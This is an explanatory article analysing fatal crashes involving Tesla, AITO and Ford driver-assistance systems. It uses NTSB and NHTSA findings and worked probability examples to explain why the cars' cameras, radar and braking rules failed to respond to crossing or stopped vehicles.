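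The car's memory held 53 kinds of measurement. During the 41-minute trip, cruise control detected a vehicle ahead seven times, but none in the last 95 seconds, when the car covered about three kilometres. The NTSB found no sign that the software had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The images on the memory card came from an unrelated earlier event, so investigators couldn't check how the trailer had appeared on camera.

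Jalopnik's *The First Fatal Crash In A Self-Driving Car Has Happened* reproduces Tesla's first explanation, that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness told the NTSB that glare wasn't a problem, so sunlight probably wasn't shining into the camera. Tesla's explanation could still be right, because a white trailer in full sun can have very little contrast with a bright sky even without glare.

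The Delray Beach crash is better evidence that the sky wasn't the whole problem. The light was poor and the background dark, and a later Tesla model still failed to brake for the side of a trailer.

In a second statement, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot's automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye's system*, Tesla said that since January 2016 Autopilot had been able to brake for anything that interrupted the "ground plane" in the car's path, if the radar signature was consistent with an obstacle. The ground plane is the road surface as the camera software reconstructs it. Tesla said the brakes had not activated at Williston because of the trailer's high white side and its radar signature, which was much like an overhead sign's.

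A crossing trailer is difficult for both the camera and radar checks. Between its wheels, the trailer's lower edge is about a metre above the road, so the camera can see the road continuing underneath. The radar detects a large reflector that, like a sign, has no speed of its own along the line of sight. The car treated the gap under the trailer as if it could drive through.

Tesla's statement implies that the radar received an echo, but the log contains no detection. Both can be true if the software discarded the echo before writing to the log. The recorded variables included the distance to a vehicle ahead, but the software does not register a rejected echo as a vehicle.

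Mobileye, which supplied the camera's vision chip, gave a simpler reason. In a statement reproduced by Electrek, it said that AEB was then defined as a system for avoiding rear-end collisions, and that its own products would detect vehicles turning across the car's path from 2018. This is true of the part of the system that recognised vehicles, but it leaves out the general obstacle check that Tesla had added. The NTSB confirms that cruise control could also brake for objects the camera couldn't classify, provided the radar detected them too. This function could in principle have braked for the trailer without recognising it as a truck, but the sensor data never met its conditions.

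### A common vehicle from an uncommon angle

About 25,500 vehicles a day used the road at Delray Beach, and 6.4% of them, or about 1,600, were heavy trucks. Trucks were common there, but a trailer broadside across the lane was a rare sight. A detector can be excellent at recognising trucks from behind but poor at recognising them from the side.

The best evidence that this mattered comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States and investigated Tesla's braking after Williston. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) reports that the Mobileye chip classified targets using a large dataset of images of the backs of vehicles, and adds in a footnote that the side of a trailer would not count as a "true" target in that dataset. The radar had a similar limitation, since it was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction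 as the car.

The evidence is weaker for Delray Beach. By then Tesla had replaced Mobileye's chip with its own vision software, and it hasn't published what data it trained that software on. The similarity of the two crashes and Tesla's remark about unusual vehicle shapes suggest that the viewpoint was a factor, but they don't prove that side views were scarce in the later training data.

Suppose that 99 of every 100 trucks in a test set are seen from behind and one from the side. The detector misses 1% of the trucks seen from behind and all of those seen from the side, so its overall miss rate is about 2%. An engineer who puts 2% into Bayes' rule will treat a missing detection as strong evidence of an empty road. But a missing detection is no evidence against a trailer across the lane, because the detector reports nothing whether the trailer is there or the road is empty.

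This resembles the mistake of using a clear-weather miss rate in fog, but it is harder to correct. Software can measure visibility and adjust the miss rate it uses, but it can't determine that a truck it has failed to detect is side-on. It could use a map to identify when it is approaching a junction, where side views are more likely.

How often a truck blocks the lane also depends on the road. A trailer across the lane is extremely rare on a motorway with slip roads and no crossing traffic, and Tesla's manual described Autopilot as designed for such roads. US 441 had 34 side roads and driveways in the five miles around the crash site. Guards at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles went in or out each day. If each one took six seconds to cross the southbound lanes, trucks would block those lanes for ten minutes a day, or 0.7% of the time. The true figure for an approaching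 car must be far lower, because some trucks turn right and most drivers wait for a gap. Even so, it would be badly wrong to assume that crossing trucks are as rare at that driveway as on a motorway.

The NTSB found that a driver could switch on Autopilot on any type of road with good enough lane markings, although systems of that generation could already identify the road type.

### Why AEB didn't cover crossing traffic

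Tesla wasn't unusual in not designing its AEB to brake for crossing trucks. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several large suppliers, and none had designed AEB to brake for crossing vehicles in any model up to 2016. In an earlier research project, carmakers had tested this on a track, and the system usually recognised the crossing target very late or not at all. The project's final report, which NHTSA quotes, also warned that braking for crossing vehicles might cause more false activations.

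Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues (2017) compared the situations directly in *A Test Track Evaluation of Tesla Model S and Mercedes C300*. They drove two 2015 cars at dummy vehicles, three times for each combination of speeds and settings.

| Dummy vehicle | Test car's speed | Tesla Model S | Mercedes C300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped, approached from behind | 15–25 mph | No collisions | No collisions |
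| Moving at 10 or 20 mph, approached from behind | 25–45 mph | Three collisions, all with cruise control off | One collision, with cruise control off |
| Braking, approached from behind | 15–35 mph | Seven collisions, six with cruise control off | Two collisions, both with cruise control off |
| Turning or driving across the car's path | 15–35 mph | No automatic braking | No automatic braking |

Both makes handled most slow and stopped targets when approaching from behind, and cruise control helped because it began slowing the car much earlier than AEB would. Neither make reacted to a crossing target at any speed tested. The dummies were the size of small cars, and the closing speed never exceeded 25 mph in the tests with stopped or steadily moving targets, so the good results are weak evidence of how the cars would respond to a truck on a motorway.

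Small changes in appearance may have affected even the rear-end tests. In one set of three runs, the Tesla's automatic emergency braking activated when the dummy had no shadow on its right side and failed to activate in the two runs where it had one. Three runs can't establish a cause, and in a different test the Tesla braked automatically despite a shadow.

AEB that braked for every possible conflict at junctions would brake far too often, because vehicles constantly approach a main road and stop, or cross it and clear the lane in time. In half of their crossing scenarios, Forkenbrock and colleagues timed the dummy to miss the car by about half a metre, so an emergency stop would have been a false alarm. The difference in timing between these near misses and a collision was well under a second.

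The argument is weaker for a long trailer. At 11 mph, the Delray Beach truck needed more than four seconds to pass any given point. Once its cab was in front of the car, the trailer was bound to follow, so there was no need to guess what the truck driver intended. The problem was then to detect the trailer in the fraction of a second left.

High speed also makes it harder for AEB to prevent a collision without interfering with the driver's steering. Tesla told NHTSA in writing that it chose AEB's interventions to minimise the risk of stopping the driver from evading a collision. At 69 mph, a car has to start braking almost two seconds before it would reach a stopped truck to avoid hitting it. A driver can still steer around the truck's rear with about one second left, assuming a hard swerve and an empty lane alongside. AEB that waits until steering is no longer possible will therefore brake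 too late to prevent the collision. Below about 35 mph, braking can still prevent a collision after it is too late to steer around the truck, which is probably part of the reason AEB performs so much better in low-speed tests. The passages on how Tesla recognised objects and filtered out false alarms are blacked out in the published copy of its answer, so those methods can't be checked.

NHTSA and the NTSB drew different conclusions from the Williston crash. NHTSA found no defect, because the systems had performed as designed and the industry's products couldn't handle crossing collisions. The NTSB accepted that the system wasn't designed to identify the truck. It named the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods. After the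 Delray Beach crash, the NTSB also cited Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking such restrictions as contributing factors. Tesla argued that such limits don't apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them.

NHTSA's reasoning works better for AEB than for cruise control, because when AEB fails to brake, the car moves as it would have without the system. Cruise control was holding the car at 69 mph on the basis that nothing was ahead, on a road where its designers had never expected it to recognise every obstacle.

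The Delray Beach driver's estate sued Tesla. In February 2025 an appeals court ruled that the estate couldn't seek punitive damages, as WUWF's *Court shields Tesla from punitive damages* (2025) reported.

### Handan and Yuncheng

On 20 January 2016, almost four months before Williston, a Tesla Model S ran into the back of a road sweeper on a motorway near Handan, in Hebei province, China, killing the Tesla's 23-year-old driver. State television broadcast dashcam footage that September. It shows the sweeper at the left edge of the road, partly in the Tesla's lane. The vehicle in front of the Tesla moves right to avoid the sweeper, but the Tesla carries straight on. Accounts differ on whether the sweeper was creeping forward or standing still.

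Tesla said at first that it couldn't tell whether Autopilot was on because the damaged car had been unable to transmit its logs. In 2018 Chinese media reported that Tesla had accepted that Autopilot was on, based on data from the car's memory card. No public record shows what the camera or the radar detected.

In the footage, the vehicle in front probably hides the sweeper from the Tesla until moving over, which could explain a late detection. The Tesla's software would have had no track of the sweeper's earlier movement and only a short time to build one. NHTSA later listed this situation, which engineers call a cut-out, among those that partial automation could not handle at the time. The sweeper also covered only part of the lane, so software that assigns objects to lanes might have placed it outside the car's path. Without the logs, both explanations are only possibilities.

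The second Chinese crash happened on the afternoon of 26 April 2024, when an AITO M7 Plus hit the back of a water truck on a motorway at Yuncheng in Shanxi province. The SUV, from a brand that the technology company Huawei developed with the carmaker Seres, caught fire, and three people died, including a two-year-old boy. AITO said the car was travelling at 115 km/h (71 mph), according to TimesLIVE's *China crash involving Huawei-backed Aito electric vehicle kills three* (2024) and other outlets.

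Reports disagree about whether the truck was moving. Carscoops' *Fatal Crash With Huawei-Backed Aito Highlights Cross-Brand Collaboration Issues In China* (2024) describes it as moving more slowly than the car. Caixin Global's *Huawei-Backed EV Brand Refutes Claims a Malfunction Caused Fatal Crash* (2024) describes it as parked, as does SHINE's *Huawei AITO crash in China claims 3 lives, investigation underway*. How much this matters depends on the radar software. A coarse speed filter would ignore the truck whether it was parked or moving at 40 km/h, while a finer one would detect the moving truck but might still discard the parked one.

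It is also unclear whether this car was using any assistance that controlled its speed. AITO said the Plus version lacked Huawei's driver-assistance package but had collision warning and AEB, according to Cliffipedia's *AITO M7*, an online encyclopaedia entry. The family asked why AEB hadn't worked. Carscoops reported that Huawei replied, in a post it later deleted, that Bosch had developed the system and that the car had been travelling above the system's working speed range. Bosch denied that the car contained its driver-assistance system or its AEB, according to Pandaily's *BOSCH China Officially Releases the Shanxi AITO M7 Accident Statement*.

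If Huawei was right about AEB's speed limit, AEB would not have braked at 115 km/h even for a clearly detected truck, so the crash doesn't show whether the sensors detected it. The companies have published no log that would settle the question, and the public record doesn't establish who made the system.

AEB may have an upper speed limit because braking from higher speeds takes more distance and a needless emergency stop is more dangerous on a fast road. Suppose, for illustration, that it worked only up to 85 km/h. Stopping from that speed takes about 35 metres of hard braking, and stopping from 115 km/h takes about 64, so at the higher speed the software has to decide to brake when the truck is almost twice as far away. But AEB can be useful without stopping the car. If it braked only 35 metres from a parked truck, the distance at which it would already have to decide at 85 km/h, it could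 still reduce the impact speed from 115 to about 77 km/h and remove more than half of the car's kinetic energy. It would still sometimes brake needlessly, though false alarms for a large object should be less common at close range than further away.

### Viewpoint and motion compared

The Chinese crashes show that a car may not brake even when it approaches a truck from behind, the angle from which detectors see most vehicles. Sweepers and water trucks are less common than other trucks, and may have a tank, brushes or warning boards where a trailer would have doors. They also move far more slowly than other motorway traffic. The unusual type and speed of the vehicles may have contributed to the crashes at Handan and Yuncheng, whereas in Florida the unusual feature was the angle.

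Driver assistance can also miss a stopped vehicle seen from behind. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) describes a January 2018 crash in which a Tesla with partial automation hit a stationary fire truck in the carpool lane of a motorway at Culver City, California.

On radar, stopped, crossing and very slow trucks all show nearly the same speed as the scenery, so the system has to rely on the camera to recognise them.

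The camera's difficulty varies more between slow and crossing trucks. The camera usually views a stopped or slow truck from behind, and the image grows steadily as the car approaches, which gives the software several seconds to identify it. A crossing truck appears side-on and may enter the lane less than three seconds before impact. Training on more side views would address the problem of recognizing the trucks at Delray Beach and Williston, but it wouldn't provide more time. To gain time, the software would have had to respond before the truck entered the lane, when the truck might still have stopped.

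## Two Ford crashes into stopped cars in 2024

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into the backs of ordinary cars stopped on American motorways, and neither Ford braked. Both Fords were using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. Both crashes happened in clear, dry weather on roads that Ford had approved for hands-free driving.

On 24 February at 9:48 p.m., the first Ford was travelling at 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70. It hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. On 3 March at 3:16 a.m., the second Ford was travelling at 72 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, through roadworks with a limit of 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had parked behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and killed the drivers of both stopped cars,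 one of whom was standing beside the Elantra while the other was getting out of it. The NTSB investigated the two crashes together.

### The 65 mph rule

Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control doesn't slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Both Fords were going faster than that, so cruise control wouldn't have slowed for the stopped cars even if the sensors had detected them.

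Ford told the NTSB that it chose this rule because false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge abutments could otherwise make the car slow suddenly in traffic. A faster car also has to identify its target from further away, where the software is more likely to choose the wrong object.

Stopping distances give some support to this argument. Suppose cruise control brakes at 3 metres per second squared, a little over a third of hard braking. The car then needs about 67 metres to stop from 45 mph, 141 metres from 65 mph and 187 metres from 75 mph. The Ford's log lists a vehicle ahead only if it is within 150 metres. At the San Antonio speed, a car braking this gently would have had to start before the Honda was close enough to appear in such a log.

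The rule is flawed because it does not depend on how strong the evidence is. Cruise control would not slow down even if the camera and radar together made a stopped car almost certain. A threshold based on the harm each error could do, like the one calculated for the truck in fog, could rise with speed if needless braking became more dangerous, but strong evidence could still exceed it. The threshold might not rise, because hitting a stopped car also does more harm at higher speed.

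BlueCruise allows hands-free driving up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, a driver can therefore have both hands off the wheel while cruise control is set to ignore a car in the lane that was already stopped when it came into range. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a crash avoidance system but doesn't mention this rule.

The rule would have applied even at the speed limit in San Antonio, but not at the posted 45 mph in Philadelphia. Ford also offers a version of cruise control that takes speed limits from signs and maps, but drivers can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. In the Philadelphia roadworks, that would have allowed 65 mph, right at the speed where the rule starts to apply. The NTSB inferred that this function was off because the car was going faster than 65 mph.

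### More confidence for braking than for a warning

With cruise control ruled out, only AEB could have braked for the stopped cars. According to the manual, Ford's AEB can respond to stationary vehicles at any speed the car can reach. But the software that combines camera and radar data scores its confidence in a detection from 0 to 5, and AEB requires a score of 5, while the collision warning has no minimum.

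The difference reflects the fact that a needless emergency stop does much more harm than a needless chime. The NTSB notes that, because of radar clutter, manufacturers may delay or rule out emergency braking for a stationary vehicle when only radar detects it. The camera then has to confirm that the vehicle is there, which is hardest at night.

A lower warning threshold makes sense if it gives the driver more time. For that, the system must get weak evidence well before it gets strong evidence, but in Philadelphia even the weak evidence came too late.

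### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

The Ford's BlueCruise computer saved readings five times a second for the two seconds before impact. In the table, the distances to the Elantra are calculated from the Ford's speed, and the other entries come from those readings.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Vehicle recorded ahead | System response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 64 m | Moving, 71 m ahead, 4.7 m to the right | None |
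| 1.8 s | 57 m | Moving, 71 m ahead, 5.1 m to the right | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 51 to 19 m | No vehicle | None |
| 0.4 s | 13 m | Stationary, 15 m ahead | None |
| 0.2 s | 6 m | Stationary, 8 m ahead | None |
| 0 s | 0 m | Stationary | Warning requested |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the Elantra. It was doing about 48 mph in the next lane and was already slightly further away than the Elantra, so distance alone doesn't explain why the log contains the Genesis but not the Elantra. Movement might explain it, because the Genesis's speed set it apart on radar, while the stopped Elantra had the same speed as the steel barrier along the edge of the road, less than two metres from the Elantra's lane.

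The software tracks several objects, but the log includes only the nearest vehicle in the Ford's path. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds, the software might have been tracking the Elantra without logging it. That is much less likely for the next second, because the Elantra should have replaced the Genesis in the log once the Genesis had left the lane. Instead, the log shows "no vehicle", the same entry as for an empty road.

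The camera software reported no threat, and its checks for a blocked lens found no problem. But a still the camera saved one second before impact shows a car about 30 metres ahead and what looks like a person beside it. The saved stills are only 160 by 120 pixels, so they are a poor guide to the images the software analysed. The Elantra stood between two street lamps, at a slight angle, with its centre brake light off, though a passing driver remembered its hazard lights flashing. The Ford's AEB could not have reacted to the person, because it responds to pedestrians only up to 50 mph.

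Because the camera had detected nothing, the NTSB concluded that the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from radar. The confidence score was still 0, so lowering AEB's requirement from 5 to 1 would not have made the car brake. The Genesis also had a score of 0, although the software had correctly identified it as a moving vehicle. It is unclear exactly what the score measures, but it may reflect confidence that an object is a threat.

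Braking on radar evidence alone would have helped little by then, since hard braking takes off at most about 7 mph in 0.4 seconds. To stop short of the Elantra, the Ford had to start braking hard about 63 metres away, almost exactly where the log begins. If it had started braking at 1.6 seconds, it would have hit the Elantra at about 31 mph. The second during which the log lists no vehicle therefore mattered more than the high threshold for braking.

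The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the log doesn't record whether it sounded. A warning then would have come too late to help. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people watching road scenes took 0.28 seconds on average to respond to a warning, even when every scene contained a hazard. The request is also slightly puzzling because Ford's system can warn on radar evidence alone for moving objects, but it had classed this object as stationary and probably had no help from the camera.

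### A swerving car as evidence

The Genesis had already swerved, a sign that something was in the lane. The NTSB called the swerve a significant cue for the Ford's driver, and software could use it too.

Suppose, as in the truck calculation, that one in every 10,000 stretches of road has a stopped vehicle, an invented base rate, and that the car in front swerves hard on 30% of those stretches and 0.1% of the others. A swerve is then 300 times as likely with a stopped vehicle as without one, and it raises the probability of a stopped vehicle from 0.01% to about 3%. If the radar also picks up a stationary echo, with the earlier likelihood ratio of 90, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability rises to about 73%. An ordinary lane change is much weaker evidence. If it happens on 50% of stretches with a stopped vehicle and 5% of the others, it raises the probability from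 0.01% to about 0.1%.

The software would therefore have to distinguish a swerve from a lane change. The Genesis's position moved 0.4 metres to the right in the fifth of a second between the two readings, a speed of 2 metres per second. A four-second lane change averages less than half that. Two readings are too few to be sure of the speed, but a longer track could give a good estimate.

Drivers also swerve to avoid potholes, animals and debris, or because they were looking at a phone. A car that braked hard at every swerve would be unpleasant and sometimes dangerous. The software could instead ease off the accelerator, warn the driver, or accept weaker evidence of an obstacle for the next few seconds.

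Whether this would have helped in Philadelphia depends on when the Genesis began to swerve. The log starts too late to show that, so the NTSB could not determine whether the crash was a cut-out, as the Handan crash probably was. In San Antonio, the Ford was probably too far back to detect a swerve ahead. A Chevrolet Cruze changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda 5 to 15 seconds before the crash, by its driver's estimate. Even five seconds before impact, the Ford was about 167 metres from the Honda, and none of the Ford's systems recorded the Cruze.

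### Why San Antonio left less evidence

The BlueCruise computer in the San Antonio car saved nothing about the crash. It should have stored what each sensor detected, the confidence scores, any warning and six camera stills. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had stopped the recording. Police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so it still had some power. The NTSB could not determine why the recording had failed. A separate stream of driving data sent to Ford ended five and a half minutes before the crash.

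The airbag and driver-monitoring computers did save data, which show that AEB was switched on, that the car never requested braking and that it held its speed. The NTSB infers that the system did not detect a hazard. But the Philadelphia car's airbag computer recorded the same thing, and that car did register the Elantra, though very late and with a confidence of 0. The San Antonio data therefore can't show whether the radar received no usable echo from the Honda, the software discarded the echo, or the system detected the Honda with too little confidence to brake.

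Federal rules cover basic crash data such as speed, which police retrieved from the airbag computer without Ford's help. No American rule required Ford to record what its driver-assistance systems were doing, and investigators needed the company's help to read the data from the BlueCruise and driver-monitoring computers. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Carmakers must report serious crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, but they can report only the ones they know about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35, while Tesla, whose cars send crash data automatically, reported 2,439. The NTSB concluded that many such crashes probably go unreported. Without a reliable count, nobody outside the companies can estimate how often these systems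 miss a stopped car.

### What the drivers were doing

In San Antonio, the road was straight and had street lighting, and the Honda was visible from about 400 metres away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver had enough time to respond but was distracted by the navigation screen and relied too much on the automation.

BlueCruise uses a camera to track where the driver is looking. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road after each, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. During the first glance at the road, the distance to the Honda fell from about 120 to 107 metres. A driver who recognised the car at once and braked hard 1.5 seconds later could just have stopped in time, but by the second glance it was too late.

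The monitoring system alerted the driver twice in the last 30 seconds before the crash, but rated him attentive for the last five. It counts a driver as distracted only after he looks away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count. The driver told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". Police found no sign that he was drunk.

The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit for driving. The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped, but said alcohol might have contributed.

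In Philadelphia, the NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found cannabis, which may have worsened the impairment. The monitoring system recorded the driver as looking at the road for the last five seconds, but its one photograph shows a hand holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car. When that person looked at the phone, the system recorded them as looking through the windscreen.

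The driver was probably using a phone, but investigators could not confirm this because they could neither examine the phone nor interview the driver. Prosecutors later charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence. Newsday reported in March 2026 that no trial date had been set.

Speed also left less time to react. The road curved, so a driver could see the Elantra from at most about 160 metres away. That gave a driver five seconds at 71 mph and almost eight at 45. The Genesis may have blocked part of this view, but the NTSB judged that an attentive driver keeping to the limit would probably have had time to react. It also judged that the Ford's warning and AEB would have been more likely to help at 45 mph.

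The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. In San Antonio, it listed the automation's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, the contributing factors were the driver's speed and Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise to its speed-limiting function.

### How often people miss rare hazards

Partial automation depends on the driver to notice what the software misses. People can spot hazards quickly when they expect them. The NTSB cites a 2019 experiment in which half the scenes contained a hazard. Younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second of video to be right 80% of the time, and older viewers about 0.45 seconds.

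Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested what happens when hazards become rare. Licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 watched clips from real dashboard cameras, each lasting a third of a second. After each clip, they pressed a key to say whether it contained a hazard, such as an animal in the road or a car braking suddenly, that would need an immediate response. A message then told them whether they were right.

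In the first experiment, 16 people watched one session in which half the clips contained a hazard and another in which 4% did. They missed hazards more than twice as often in the 4% session. A later experiment with 32 people compared hazard rates of 10% and 1%, and at 1% the viewers missed 57% of the hazards, according to the NTSB. In a separate experiment, letting people correct a slip of the finger did not remove the effect. Telling people about the effect beforehand did not remove it either.

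The viewers could still see hazards as well as before, but they needed stronger evidence before they reported one. Kosovicheva and colleagues describe this as a shift in the criterion for saying yes, which works like a threshold in software. Some shift is correct when hazards are rare. Suppose a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If half the clips contain hazards, a viewer should report one when the evidence is more likely with a hazard than without, which means a likelihood ratio above 1. If only 1% of clips contain hazards, the ratio should be above 99. The experiment treated the two errors alike, since both produced the message "incorrect". If a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio needed at 1% would fall to about 0.1, and viewers should report a hazard even when the evidence points somewhat against one.

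The 57% therefore can't be used to estimate how often drivers miss a stopped car. Real drivers have far more to lose from a miss, and they usually have longer than a third of a second. The figure is also rough, because each viewer probably saw only about five hazards in the 1% session.

Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined the same results with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. Viewers missed fewer of the hazards that the raters considered more dangerous. Even so, in the first experiment they missed the most dangerous quarter at least twice as often when hazards were rare, a rise of 12 percentage points. Misses for that quarter also rose by 12 points in the comparison of 10% with 1% prevalence, but with so few hazards the rise could have been due to chance.

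Real driving is harder in some ways than watching the clips. Song and Wolfe point out that even a 1% hazard rate is far higher than drivers normally meet. The effect was also smaller when viewers got no feedback after each clip, but drivers always get feedback, because every uneventful mile suggests that they didn't need to brake. Good automation strengthens that impression. If the software handles 99 of every 100 hazards, the driver has to act on only one and learns from the rest that the car will cope.

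The brief clips are a fairly good model of the driver in San Antonio, whose last three glances at the road lasted 0.4 seconds or less, but a poor model of an attentive driver with a 12-second view. The NTSB also cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which hazards appeared just after drivers looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds from a collision. After glances inside the car of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond and never crashed. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds (BlueCruise allowed five), they took 2 seconds on average and crashed more often.

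Both crashes provide good evidence that people can notice a stopped car. The drivers of the Cruze and the Genesis both avoided one, although the Genesis then spun into the barriers. The Cruze had no cruise control. A driver who is steering and controlling the speed has to keep watching the road, while a driver using BlueCruise can look away for several seconds without consequence. Studies that the NTSB reviewed found that drivers do more things unrelated to driving when partial automation is on.

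A human backup, like a second sensor, helps less if it misses the same hazards as the software. On a dark, quiet motorway, a stopped car is harder for the camera to detect, and the driver is less likely to expect one. If the software misses one stopped car in ten and the driver misses half of those, the two together miss one in twenty. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, compared crash rates for Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation and for similar cars that had only crash-avoidance systems. It found no additional benefit from the partial automation.

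### Ford's position and the board's reply

According to Spotlight PA (2026), Ford says that BlueCruise isn't fully autonomous and monitors drivers to make sure they watch the road. The company told the NTSB that it would not expect any current AEB system based on radar and camera to reach a high enough confidence level to brake in conditions like these, citing the high speed, the stationary target, the darkness and the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles. It also said that its balance between missed vehicles and needless braking was in line with the rest of the industry.

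The NTSB largely accepted the technical argument, concluding that both crashes were probably beyond what the Ford's warning and braking systems could handle, though a new federal standard covers such situations. The Mach-E had done well in official tests of automatic emergency braking with a stopped car ahead, but the fastest test was at about 50 mph.

The NTSB did not accept that drivers could be expected to allow for these limits. The manual says AEB works up to the car's top speed but may perform worse at night, which the agency called somewhat conflicting. Board member Michael Graham told a public meeting that carmakers disclose the difficulty with stationary objects only in manuals that many people never read in full, Spotlight PA reported.

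The NTSB asked Ford to keep AEB switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use, to limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit, and to detect repeated short glances away from the road and phones held in the driver's view of the road. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that would set each system's maximum speed according to what it can handle. These changes would give the sensors and the driver more time without causing more needless braking. The NTSB did not ask Ford to drop the 65 mph rule or to let AEB act on weaker evidence. On a road with a 70 mph limit, cruise control could still travel at the limit without responding to a stopped car, unless the guidelines led Ford to lower the system's maximum speed.

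## Tesla's camera-only system in glare, fog and dust

The Fords in Texas and Pennsylvania had radar but made little use of it for stopped cars. Tesla gave up radar altogether. It began building the Model 3 and Model Y for North America without radar in May 2021, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021), and did the same with the Model S and Model X in mid-February 2022, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Launches Camera-Based Autopilot for Model S/X, as Radar Dropped* (2022). A software update also turned off the radar in older cars.

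Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called radar one of the last "crutches" the company wanted to discard. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which he wrote that cameras had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that it added more error than information. He also argued that cameras and a neural network should be enough because people drive with eyes and a brain.

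Electrek (2021) reported Tesla's warning that some Autopilot features would be limited at first. Krisher (2021) reported for the Associated Press that the magazine Consumer Reports had withdrawn its "Top Pick" status from the affected cars and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to remove its highest award. Tesla had announced the change only two days earlier, so both organizations probably based their decisions on the missing sensor rather than on any test of the new system.

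Alongside the change, Tesla developed degradation detection, software that recognises when a camera can no longer see well enough and warns the driver. Tesla sent it to new and existing cars as an update. The investigation that followed concerns how this software works with Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's partial automation for city streets and motorways. The driver must supervise FSD at all times, despite its name.

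### Two judgements about an empty image

A camera-only system has to judge both whether the image shows an obstacle and whether the image is clear enough to show one. The second judgement is trivial on a clear day, but in fog the first is unreliable without it, because a detector reports nothing both when the road is empty and when the image is too poor to reveal a truck.

Suppose the detector misses 1% of stopped trucks when the view is clear and 90% when it is impaired. If *d* is the probability that the view is impaired, the miss rate to use in Bayes' rule is

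miss rate = 0.9*d* + 0.01(1 − *d*)

When *d* is only 0.1, the miss rate is 9.9%, about ten times the rate for a clear view. Even a small chance that the camera is impaired should therefore make detecting nothing much weaker evidence that the road is clear. Software that classifies the camera only as impaired or unimpaired keeps using the 1% miss rate until *d* passes a cutoff. Passing the cutoff can also make the software drop a vehicle it was already tracking.

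Recognising that the view is impaired doesn't reveal where a truck is. In the earlier invented example, one 150-metre stretch in 10,000 has a stopped truck. If the camera is the only sensor and detects nothing, the probability of a truck is about 0.009% per stretch with an impaired view and 0.0001% with a clear one. Both are far below the 0.1% needed to justify braking. But over 15 kilometres the car covers 100 such stretches, and its chance of meeting a truck that it can't detect is about 0.9% with an impaired view and 0.01% with a clear one. With an impaired view, the car should therefore slow down or hand over to the driver in good time, rather than make an emergency stop or continue at full speed. It can do so only if the software recognises the impairment.

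That judgement is hard to automate. Fog and an overcast sky both look pale and smooth. Low sun may wash out only the part of the image that contains the next vehicle. Lane markings 15 metres ahead can stay visible after a truck at 100 metres has disappeared, so the car can keep steering well, with no sign to the driver that anything is wrong.

### The fatal crash in Arizona

One of the crashes that led to the federal investigation happened just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona. An Associated Press story carried by KQED gives the police account. Two vehicles had collided and were blocking the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the 4Runner and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. (NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, perhaps because midnight had already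 passed in universal time.)

Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* identifies the woman as Johna Story and reports that blinding sun glare had caused the first collision and that the Tesla was using FSD when it hit her at high speed. This was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case was settled on undisclosed terms.

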